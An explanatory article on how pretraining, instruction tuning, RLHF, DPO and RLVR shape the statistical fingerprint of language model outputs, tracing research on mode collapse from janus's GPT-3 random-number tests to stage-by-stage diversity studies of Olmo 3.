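# How preference fine-tuning changes the statistical fingerprint of language model outputs

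## How language models are trained and what a statistical fingerprint is

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next piece is to follow. Developers train a chatbot in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to continue text of all kinds, most of it from the web. In post-training, which covers all later training, it learns to follow instructions and give the sort of answer that people prefer. A base model, which has only been pretrained, and the instruct model produced from it by post-training may hold much the same knowledge, but they differ in how much their answers vary, which words they overuse and how reliable their probabilities are. A model's statistical fingerprint consists of regularities like these that distinguish its output from human writing or from another model's output.

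People often blame the change in fingerprint on preference fine-tuning, the part of post-training that relies on judgments of which of two answers is better. It is hard to tell from a finished chatbot whether they are right, because the chatbot has been through every stage of training in sequence. It therefore helps to know what each stage optimises.

### Tokens, sampling and temperature

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's LLaMA has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000 possible tokens at each step (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, *RLHF Deciphered*, 2024). The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. If a model gives "The" a probability of 0.2 at the start of a text, and "cat" a probability of 0.05 after "The", then "The cat" has a probability of 0.01.

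To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probabilities themselves come from raw scores, and the program can divide the scores by a number t, the temperature, before converting them:

p(i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

Here uᵢ is the raw score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At t = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. Suppose they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three candidate words. At t = 0.5 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at t = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. *Decoding Decoded* (2024), a study of sampling settings, states the general rule that high temperatures flatten the distribution and low ones sharpen it.

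Other settings exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed nucleus sampling in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* after examining what GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, wrote without it. Text sampled from the full distribution became incoherent, which they attributed to tens of thousands of improbable tokens whose combined probability is too high. Searching for the most probable continuation produced repetitive text, in one case the name of a Mexican university over and over. They also note that lower temperatures improve quality but reduce diversity. A text can therefore look monotonous because of the sampling settings alone, so a fair comparison of two models has to use the same settings for both.

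### Pretraining

In pretraining, developers adjust the network to make each next token in a very large corpus of real text as probable as possible, on average. They do this by minimising the average of −log π(next token | text so far), where π is the probability the model assigns. Chaudhari and colleagues show that this amounts to fitting the probability distribution that generated the corpus.

If a third of the documents with a given opening continue in one way, the pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives that continuation a probability of one third. Pretraining therefore pushes a model to match the variety of the text in its corpus. This is why researchers use base models as the baseline when they study what post-training has narrowed.

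A base model makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?" A base model may well continue with similar questions about Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common on the web.

The training phases now overlap, though. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training stages are all public. The base models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, then 100 billion tokens in "midtraining", then 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. The midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning. Base models of this generation have therefore already been trained on the kind of text used in post-training, so comparing a finished model with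 its base may understate how far the finished model has moved from ordinary web text.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, also known as supervised fine-tuning or SFT, keeps the pretraining loss but trains the model on prompts paired with good answers. Developers usually leave the prompt out of the loss so that the model learns to produce answers rather than predict what users type. They also wrap each conversation in a chat template, a fixed pattern of special tokens that marks which words come from the user and which from the assistant. Because instruct models are normally given this template and base models are not, part of any difference between their fingerprints may come from the prompt format.

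The size and source of the data have changed since 2022. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model from that year whose recipe ChatGPT followed, was trained at this stage on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by hired labellers (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million examples, which Lambert describes as mostly synthetic, drawn from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. Training on another model's outputs is a form of distillation and can carry over that model's habits of style. If a model starts using a word unusually often at this stage, the cause may be preference judgments used to train the other model.

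### Reward models and RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has people compare answers, because saying which of two answers is better is much easier than writing a perfect one. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so "human preference" here means a fairly noisy average of tastes.

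The next step is to fit a reward model, a network that turns a prompt and an answer into a single score. It rests on an old statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers one item depends only on the difference between two scores. The loss for the reward model is

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) ]

where x is the prompt, y⁺ the answer that the judge preferred, y⁻ the answer that the judge rejected, and r(x, y) the score. E stands for the average over all the comparisons in the data set, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the reward model puts the chance of the human verdict at σ(1), about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores the wrong way round the chance drops to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Adding the same constant to every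 score changes nothing.

Then the language model itself trains against these scores. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (usually one named PPO, for proximal policy optimization) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is to choose the model π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π(· | x) ‖ π₀(· | x) )

In the first term, E is the average over prompts x from the training set and answers y generated by π, and r is the reward model from the previous step, now frozen. π₀ is the reference model, normally the instruction-tuned model from which this stage starts. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much π differs from π₀. It is the average of log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] over answers that π generates, and it equals zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The number β sets how strongly this difference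 is penalized.

A simple example shows how small the KL penalty can be relative to the gain in reward. Suppose only two answers exist, the reference model gives each a probability of one half, and the reward model scores them 1 and 0. Changing the probabilities to 90% and 10% raises the expected reward by 0.4 and produces a KL divergence of 0.37 (in natural logarithms). In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used β = 0.05, a value they took from earlier work and their own trials. With that β, the penalty is about 0.02, roughly one-twentieth of the gain in reward.

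The reward term does not favour variety, and on its own it would be highest if the model always gave the single best-scoring answer. Only the KL penalty counteracts this. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that the penalty keeps the model where the reward model is accurate, and also preserves diversity and prevents mode collapse, the concentration of outputs on a few typical answers where many would be acceptable. How well it preserves diversity depends on β and on the rewards. OpenAI added a second constraint to InstructGPT's training, a term that continued to reward the model for predicting pretraining text, because scores on standard language tasks had dropped without it.

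As Lambert points out, instruction tuning pushes the model towards particular next tokens, whereas RLHF uses evaluations of whole responses to train the model on what to avoid as well as what to produce.

### DPO

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is costly and often unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round both. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, and by rearranging it they could express the reward through the language model's own probabilities. Put that expression into the reward-model loss and the separate reward model disappears:

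L(π) = −E[ log σ( β log[ π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x) ] ) ]

In direct preference optimization (DPO), each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference model. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. The model trains on a fixed set of pairs and generates no text during training.

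DPO and RLHF in theory have the same optimum, so it makes sense to treat both as preference fine-tuning, but in practice they can produce different models. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely and the probability they lose shifts to answers that no judge compared.

### RLVR, and why the order matters

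Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) follows the same procedure as RLHF but replaces the reward model, which is trained on human preferences, with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. It uses a constant reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and keeps the KL penalty. Its roughly 30,000 prompts were mathematics problems and instructions with a checkable constraint. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, notes that RLVR needs neither the reward model of RLHF nor the paired comparisons of DPO.

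A checker's score does not depend on style, which matters for the fingerprint. A terse solution and a chatty one earn the same ten points if both end in the right number. The Tülu 3 results fit this. In the 8-billion-parameter model, RLVR raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3 to 87.6. On AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's chat answers, the score rose only from 33.5 to 34.5. Nobody measured word choice or diversity there, so the results are thin evidence about either, but they do suggest that RLVR makes a narrower kind of change than preference training.

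That run also used preference data. It started from a DPO model, and the value network, which estimates future reward during training, was initialized from a reward model. Mixing training methods like this is common. The Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3 went through SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 alternated supervised and reinforcement learning stages. The September 2026 version of Lambert's book describes a newer trend in which developers train several specialist models and distil them into one. Kimi K3 was distilled from nine such models.

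A difference between a company's base model and its chatbot therefore cannot, by itself, be attributed to preference fine-tuning. Isolating that effect requires the checkpoints in between, which Ettinger and colleagues released along with the data. They also released RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base model to RLVR with no preference stage.

### Four levels of a fingerprint

Post-training can change the next-token distribution, the spread of answers to one prompt, the frequencies of words and grammatical constructions over many texts, and how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy. These four properties require different measurements, and a change in one may not change the others.

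**The next-token distribution.** The standard measure is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

If four possible next words each have a probability of 0.25, the entropy is 2 bits, as much uncertainty as two coin tosses. If one word has a probability of 0.97 and the others have 0.01 each, the entropy is 0.24 bits. Any model produces both flat and peaked distributions. Holtzman and colleagues show contexts where dozens of nouns or verbs would fit, and others where almost all the probability is on one token. A fingerprint at this level is a change in how often each kind of distribution occurs, with peaked ones in more contexts. Temperature also changes the entropy. The three candidate words from the earlier example have 1.30 bits at t = 1 and 0.86 at t = 0.5.

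**The spread of answers to one prompt.** In principle entropy also works for whole answers, but nobody can list every possible answer, so researchers draw a sample and measure how much its members differ. One way is to count distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The two answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" together contain six words, four of them distinct, and four two-word runs, three of them distinct, which gives ratios of 0.67 and 0.75. Longer texts repeat themselves more, so they score lower simply because of their length. Kirk and colleagues therefore use a version that corrects for length, which matters because RLHF has a known bias towards long answers, and average it over runs of one to five words.

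Counting words misses paraphrase. "Go to bed earlier" and "Turn in sooner" give the same advice but share no words. Embedding distance addresses this by using a network to convert each answer into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors pointing in similar directions. The measure is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all pairs of answers. If two of three answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the third has similarities of 0.5 and 0.4 to them, the average is 0.6 and the embedding distance is 0.4. Without the third answer, the distance would be 0.1. Kirk and colleagues add a third measure, which uses a model that judges whether sentences contradict or imply one another.

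Measured diversity depends heavily on which answers are sampled. For per-prompt diversity, Kirk and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 1, scored each set of 16, and averaged the scores. For across-prompt diversity, they took one answer from each prompt and scored those 500 texts together. If a model gives every user the same bread recipe and the same advice about sleep, it has no per-prompt diversity but may still have high across-prompt diversity. Opening every answer with the same phrase reduces across-prompt diversity too. In their experiments on summarization and instruction following with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, RLHF cut per-prompt diversity substantially compared with instruction tuning alone. The drop across prompts was smaller and appeared only on some of the measures.

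Training can also change the statistics of single tokens and whole answers in different ways. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured both after each step of a controlled pipeline and found that supervised and reward-based training affect them differently. A study that reports only one therefore doesn't show how the other changed.

**Word and grammar frequencies over many texts.** A model may use some word, punctuation mark or construction more often than people do across a corpus. Such habits are very hard to see in a single text. If human writers use a word once in a million words and a model uses it thirty times, a 500-word answer from the model has only about a 1.5% chance of containing it. Ten thousand such answers would contain it about 150 times, compared with 5 times in the same amount of human writing. Formatting also belongs at this level,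 including the lists and emojis that Lambert mentions as typical of modern chatbots.

**Calibration** is the match between a model's probabilities and its accuracy. When a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% probability are right. If only 60% are right, the model is overconfident. Calibration error usually averages such gaps over the whole range of probabilities. Unlike the other levels, calibration cannot be measured from the text alone, because it requires an answer key and either the model's probabilities or its stated confidence.

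### Detectors, attribution and watermarks

People who use the fingerprint to detect machine text mostly report their success as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). A detector gives each text a score, and the AUROC is the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human one. Suppose three machine texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two human texts score 0.5 and 0.2. The machine text scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank human text as more machine-like. The AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off score, so a detector with a good AUROC can still label many human texts as machine-written if the cut-off is badly set.

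Detection, attribution and watermarking are easy to confuse. Detection means determining whether a machine wrote a text. Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, distinguish detectors that learn from labelled examples, such as the commercial GPTZero, from zero-shot detectors such as Fast-DetectGPT, which look for statistical differences between human and machine text without that training. Attribution means determining which model or family of models wrote a text, so it relies on differences between models rather than features common to all machine text. In watermarking, whoever runs the model deliberately biases its choice of tokens, and someone with the key can later test for that bias instead of relying on the model's natural fingerprint. Watermarking depends on entropy, because a program can bias the choice only where the model leaves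 more than one token plausible.

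## GPT-3's successive versions and the first reports of mode collapse

In 2022 OpenAI offered several versions of GPT-3, some base models and some post-trained. People who switched between them noticed that the post-trained versions tended to give much the same answer every time. Janus, a pseudonymous writer at the AI alignment startup Conjecture, published the report that linked this to RLHF. Janus called it "mode collapse", after a common fault of generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model.

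### The number 97

In Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), janus compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a version that followed instructions. The prompt contained a request for a random integer between 0 and 100 and the start of an answer, "Ok, the integer is", so the next token should be the number. OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out the models, could show the most likely numbers and their probabilities after a single query. Sampling would have been slower and much noisier. Even with a uniform distribution over the 101 numbers, 100 draws would miss about 37 of them by chance.

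Davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 had a much sharper peak at 97. When the prompt was worded differently, text-davinci-002's most likely number was usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10% to about 70%.

That is a wide range for the word "collapse" to cover. A uniform distribution over 101 numbers has an entropy of 6.66 bits. If one number has a probability of 10% and the others share the rest equally, that number is ten times as likely as under the uniform distribution, but the entropy only falls to 6.45 bits. If its probability is 70%, the entropy falls to 2.87 bits.

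The blogger Scott Alexander had already described janus's experiments in *Janus' GPT Wrangling*, on Astral Codex Ten. The prompt in that post was different, and the top number was 63, at 36%. Alexander attributed the change to training on human feedback and wrote that the newer model seemed "colder" than the old one even at the same temperature setting. But a lower temperature can't be the whole explanation, because temperature never changes which token ranks first. Lowering davinci's temperature would only have made 42, already its top answer, more likely.

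Janus also raised the temperature of text-davinci-002 on the question "Are bugs real?", where its reply was nearly always that there is no one answer. A temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9, the text became nonsense before it diverged much from the usual reply.

People are bad at picking random numbers, which might have explained the results, since a model that predicts what a person would write need not produce an even distribution. To rule this out, janus wrote prompts in which someone merely reports the roll of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 still favoured the highest number. But when the prompt imitated a Python session, the model's distribution was relatively flat, even flatter than davinci's. The same code was much less effective inside a chat. The model's outputs could therefore look collapsed or varied depending on the format of the prompt.

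### The correction

RLHF seemed a likely cause of mode collapse, because reward models don't reward variety. Janus had taken for granted that OpenAI used RLHF on text-davinci-002, and nobody objected for months. Then several credible sources told janus that OpenAI hadn't. Janus removed "due to RLHF" from the post's title, added a correction at the top and announced the correction separately in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*.

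OpenAI soon disclosed in an index of its models that it had trained text-davinci-002 with FeedME, its name for supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model outputs that labellers had rated 7 out of 7. The newer text-davinci-003 was the RLHF model, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* confirms.

Human preferences still influenced text-davinci-002, because the ratings determined which outputs it learned from. Suppose half of a model's answers are cautious and half are blunt, and labellers give full marks to 40% of the cautious ones and 10% of the blunt ones. If only answers with full marks are kept, 80% of them will be cautious, and so will 80% of the answers from a model trained to imitate them.

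The rated outputs may also have passed on traits of earlier models. Jan Leike of OpenAI said the outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models", with very few, if any, from base models. He didn't specify how OpenAI had trained these models. If it had used RLHF on some of them, text-davinci-002 could have picked up its narrowness from them by distillation. The correction therefore rules out RLHF as the direct cause of the peak at 97, but not as an indirect cause.

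Davinci was probably the wrong baseline as well. Microsoft Learn's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* reproduces OpenAI's list, in which text-davinci-002 is based on code-davinci-002, a later base model trained on text and code. Janus had suspected this and noted that code-davinci-002's number predictions were usually very similar to davinci's, so the original comparison was little affected.

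### The retest

Conjecture repeated the test once a base model, a supervised model and an RLHF model were all available. It published the results in early 2023, around the release of GPT-4, as *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*. On janus's original prompt, the RLHF model did not collapse to 97.

| Model | Training | Result on the original prompt |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Pretraining only | Fairly even, slight peak at 42 |
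| code-davinci-002 | Pretraining only, on text and code | No sharp peak |
| text-davinci-002 | Supervised, on demonstrations and top-rated outputs | Sharp peak at 97 |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | No collapse on 97 |

On a second prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random between 1 and 100", the base model had the lowest entropy. This result is the more surprising of the two but also the less reliable. The post carries a note that it is "somewhat weaker than hoped", because text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer that prompt with a number. The original version had mistakenly used davinci as the base model. When commenters pointed this out, one author replied that code-davinci-002, unlike davinci, did not seem to have starkly the lowest entropy on any prompt, and then reworked the post to use code-davinci-002 instead.

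The wider comparison measured entropy on four prompts, and the base model did not consistently have the highest. Two of the prompts came from janus's post. The other two imitated a Python session and a command line, and janus had already shown that a Python prompt flattened the distribution of text-davinci-002, so there was little reason to expect a collapse in half of the test. Every prompt also asked for a random number, and the figures above show that a top answer with 10% of the probability barely changes the entropy.

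The retest refuted the idea that RLHF always produces this kind of collapse, or that only RLHF does. It could not show that RLHF narrows a model less than supervised training in general. It is also unclear how the two post-trained models were related, because OpenAI described text-davinci-003 only as an improvement on text-davinci-002. If RLHF started from text-davinci-002, it must have undone the collapse, but it may have started from another checkpoint that never collapsed.

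The retest also included a theoretical explanation for its result: the KL penalty in RLHF keeps the model's entropy close to the base model's, while ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. This argument is incomplete because the penalty in the InstructGPT recipe measures distance from the instruction-tuned model, so it would preserve whatever narrowness that model already had. The retest also included the caveat that its mathematical bound on the change in entropy might be too loose to matter in practice.

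In the comments, the writer Gwern, who had used these models for poetry, disagreed with the conclusion. Gwern thought davinci was the most varied, followed by text-davinci-002, and that the RLHF model was the narrowest, writing hopelessly sentimental verse whatever the request. Gwern suspected that next-token entropy was the wrong measure. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had told janus about a model that OpenAI accidentally overtrained to produce positive sentiment, until every story ended at a wedding party. Such a model might have many plausible words at each step, and therefore normal entropy, even though its stories all end the same way. Gwern proposed comparing embeddings of whole texts instead. One of the post's authors had already tried this and given up because the embeddings placed similar completions far apart.

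So the two sides were partly talking about different levels of the fingerprint, since a model can choose evenly among the numbers from 0 to 100 and still write poems that all sound alike.

### Hamilton's 4,374 stories

Hamilton (2024), in *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, used whole texts to test whether OpenAI's models could still write as a wide range of authors. The prompts varied the writer's education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender, the intended audience, and the type of story, such as a folktale. Each of these six descriptors had three settings, including "not specified" for most of them, and there were two ways of phrasing the request, for a total of 1,458 prompts. Hamilton gave every prompt to three models at temperature 1, with a limit of 400 tokens per story.

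The oldest model, davinci-instruct-beta, had only instruction tuning. The second, text-davinci-003, was trained with RLHF. OpenAI tuned the third, gpt-3.5-turbo, further for conversation and used it in the free version of ChatGPT.

Hamilton then ran BERTopic, a program that groups texts with similar content, on each model's stories. Most of the two older models' stories fell into no coherent group, and the rest formed groups based on common words such as "said" and "just". The stories from gpt-3.5-turbo formed more groups, and much more specific ones, such as one based on the words "kofi, tree, village, man". Because stories form a group only when several of them resemble one another, the additional groups suggest more repetition. The names Amara, Rachel and Mary also appeared only in the newest model's stories or more often there than in the others', and they recurred even when the description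 of the author changed.

These repeated names are good evidence that gpt-3.5-turbo reused its material across prompts. The topic counts are harder to interpret because rambling stories fit no group, so part of the difference between models may come from better writing. Hamilton generated one story per prompt from each model, so the study measured only diversity across prompts.

Hamilton concluded that mode collapse had grown with successive versions and suspected "overalignment" as the cause. But the timing doesn't fit RLHF very well as the cause. The first version trained with RLHF, text-davinci-003, looked much like its predecessor on the topic measure, and the clear change came one version later.

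Little is known about what OpenAI changed at that point. It might have used more RLHF, different preference data, a new set of example conversations or outputs from another model, and any of these could make stories more alike. Different base models also complicate the comparison, since davinci-instruct-beta belonged to the original GPT-3 line and text-davinci-003 to the later GPT-3.5 series. Hamilton tested no base model, so we can't tell how repetitive the stories would have been before post-training. Hamilton also warned that OpenAI was about to withdraw some of the models, and recommended that later studies use models with downloadable weights.

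### The number test on models with known training stages

To find out which training stage causes a collapse, researchers need the base, SFT and RLHF (or DPO) versions of the same model, and enough different prompts that one odd wording can't determine the result. Once such checkpoints were public, researchers returned to asking models for random numbers.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked several versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for an integer from 0 to 10 until each had given 1,500 valid answers. The base model's answers were closest to uniform, though 7 was already the most common by a small margin. Every post-trained version favoured 7 far more heavily. Of these, the version with only supervised training deviated least from uniform, and Meta's own Instruct model, which answered 7 most of the time, deviated most. The supervised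 stage caused a collapse, as it had for text-davinci-002, but the versions with preference training collapsed further. On the "97" prompt, the 2023 retest had found the opposite effect of preference training.

To address the problem of wording, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, tested four successive checkpoints each of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 on 15 tasks, such as rolling a die or naming a prime under 50. For each task, they began the answer in 100 different ways, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to "Yeet! The number is literally", and collected 2,000 valid answers per opening. The base models' distributions varied a great deal with the opening. After SFT, the 100 distributions were nearly identical. DPO and the final reinforcement learning stage mostly concentrated probability further on numbers that were already likely.

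In both model families, the common distribution after SFT closely resembled one that the base model had produced with a particular opening. Samanta and colleagues infer that SFT selects a pattern the base model already contained. That may be right, but they picked the closest match out of 100 after seeing the SFT results, which makes a good match easier to find. In janus's 2022 results, by contrast, the base model kept its slight lean towards 42 under most wordings, while the tuned model's top number changed. However, janus rewrote whole prompts, while Samanta and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and changed only the start of the answer.

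Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, returned to janus's method of reading the probabilities directly, but added a check that the 2023 retest lacked. Before comparing distributions, Ansari measured how much of each model's probability went to valid numbers and dropped models with less than 10%. When the remaining 15 pairs of base and instruct models were asked for a number from 1 to 30, the instruct model's distribution was further from uniform in every pair. The favoured number varied from model to model, and the base model's top choice was a poor predictor of the instruct model's. Each pair includes only the base model and the final instruct model, so the results cannot separate the effects of SFT from those of preference training.

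The size of the effect varied widely between models given the same request for a random number. Ansari measured it as the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform. For SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, that share rose from 15% to 26%. For Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, it rose from 14% to 97%, with almost all the probability on 17. Testing only one of these models would have shown either a mild bias or a near-total collapse.

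## Which training stage narrows Olmo 3's answers

The most thorough stage-by-stage study of output diversity used the intermediate checkpoints of Olmo 3. It found that the same training stage can remove a lot of variety from one version of a model and almost none from another.

### Earlier experiments

In 2023, Kirk and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RLHF. They trained LLaMA to summarize Reddit posts, first on about 120,000 posts with human summaries, then by reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on about 64,000 comparisons. They found a large drop in per-prompt diversity after RLHF only on this task, and only with the n-gram and embedding measures, not the one based on contradiction and implication. In initial tests on instruction-following models, they saw no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF. They suspected this was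 because their measures suit outputs of about a sentence and the RLHF answers were longer.

They also tested whether the reward model caused the loss of variety. In best-of-16 sampling, the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the reward model selects one, with no further training. On the first two measures, summaries of different posts chosen this way were at least as varied as ordinary SFT summaries, whereas RLHF summaries were slightly less varied. So the reward model can't fully explain why the RLHF summaries grew more alike, and the optimization must also have contributed.

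They also found that per-prompt diversity fell further when they raised the KL penalty. This is harder to explain, because a stronger penalty should preserve more diversity. The decline can't continue indefinitely, because an infinitely strong penalty would leave the SFT model unchanged.

Kirk and colleagues measured diversity against the SFT model, so their results show how much RLHF removes but not how much SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony et al., 2024) covered both steps. According to the literature summary in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), O'Mahony's group attributed the loss of diversity in creative tasks to the reward step, Dang and colleagues (2025) attributed the loss in reasoning to SFT, and Peeperkorn and colleagues (2025) found the steepest drop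 in story writing at DPO. These groups studied different tasks with different training setups, so each could be right about its own case.

### Three routes from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the other twelve came from three training routes.

The Think route produces a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Its SFT data consists of about 2.3 million worked solutions from only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The model then goes through DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and RLVR on about 105,000 prompts. The Instruct route has the same three stages but produces a model that answers directly. Its 2.2 million SFT examples contain no reasoning and come from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The RL-Zero route skips SFT and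 DPO. Its six models differ in their reward criteria and training length.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, most of which had 500 prompts. The tasks included news summaries, school mathematics, Python programming, fiction and questions on contested topics. For the Think models, the researchers scored only the final answers, without the reasoning. All models ran at temperature 0.6. The recommended setting for the base model is 1, but the lower temperature reduced its average embedding distance by only 11%.

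### The loss at each stage

The table shows how embedding distance changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's value, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93% |

On the Think route, almost all of the narrowing happened at SFT. The Instruct route also narrowed answers more at SFT than at DPO, both on average and in nine of the 15 tasks. The six exceptions were the two news summarization tasks, algebra, geometry, predicting a program's output, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues describe Instruct as the route that collapses at DPO, which their averages only partly support.

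The SFT figure for Instruct is also a net figure, because it reflects two rounds of supervised training. Instruct's SFT started from the Think model, which had already been through its own SFT. That first round, on reasoning from two teachers, reduced diversity to 38% of the base model's level. The second, on the broader data, raised it to 62%. DPO then undid nearly all of that gain, cutting diversity to 39%, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 34%.

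SFT can therefore increase diversity as well as reduce it, at least when it starts from a model whose outputs have already narrowed. Karouzos and colleagues think the broader data probably caused the recovery, but they note that retraining a collapsed model may have its own effects. Separating these explanations would require a model trained on the Instruct data directly from the base model, which the Olmo 3 checkpoints don't include.

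Karouzos and colleagues argue that DPO removed much more diversity from Instruct than from Think because Think had little left to lose. If so, DPO should have had similar effects on tasks where the two models were similarly diverse beforehand, and the paper's per-task scores roughly fit this. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, DPO reduced the embedding distance from 0.112 to 0.095 for Instruct and from 0.109 to 0.081 for Think. On IFEval, which tests instructions with checkable constraints, Instruct fell from 0.172 to 0.154 and Think from 0.191 to 0.165. But on a news summarization task where Instruct had kept much more diversity than Think, DPO cut Instruct from 0.223 to 0.075 and Think from 0.083 to 0.059.

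This pattern makes it risky to attribute a loss of variety to the stage in which it occurs. If SFT has already made the answers similar, DPO will appear to have little effect, even if it would have narrowed the answers of a more varied model.

Reinforcement learning slightly increased Think's diversity on most tasks but slightly reduced Instruct's on average. Instruct's drop was much larger on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where its embedding distance fell from 0.141 to 0.078. Both routes used the same method, a version of RLVR without a KL penalty.

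The RL-Zero models kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but they also changed much less. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. A judge model preferred their fiction to the base model's about half the time, as expected if it hadn't improved. RLVR therefore doesn't always narrow a model, but these results don't show that it can turn the base model into a good assistant while keeping the variety.

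### What the Vendi Score counts

Embedding distances such as 0.32 and 0.12 are hard to picture, so Karouzos and colleagues also report the Vendi Score, which expresses diversity as an effective number of different answers. For K answers, they build a table of the cosine similarities between every pair and divide each entry by K. The eigenvalues of this table, written λᵢ, add up to 1 and describe how the set is spread over independent directions. The score is

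VS = exp( −Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ )

The sum is an entropy, calculated with natural logarithms, and the exponential converts it to a count. If all sixteen answers are identical, the only non-zero eigenvalue is 1 and the score is 1. If the answers have nothing in common, all sixteen eigenvalues are 1/16 and the score is 16. If the answers form two unrelated groups of eight identical answers, the score is 2.

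Averaged over the tasks, the Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for both finished models. On GSM8K, Think's final score was 1.3. The researchers interpret the score as a number of "modes", but a value near 2 doesn't mean the answers fall into two groups. Sixteen answers that all differ slightly, with a similarity of 0.88 between every pair, would score about 1.9.

Karouzos and colleagues calculate the score from the same similarities as the embedding distance. The two measures will usually agree, so the score isn't independent evidence of a collapse.

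### More varied words, more similar stories

The n-gram measure often moved the other way. On WritingPrompts, a collection of fiction prompts, Think's score for distinct n-grams rose from the base model's 0.23 to 0.80, which indicates far more varied stories. Over the same training, the embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi Score from 6.9 to 2.6, both of which indicate far less variety.

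Two stories, like two paraphrases of the same advice, can share few word sequences and still count as similar by embedding distance. Karouzos and colleagues explain their result by saying that the trained models express much the same content in varied language.

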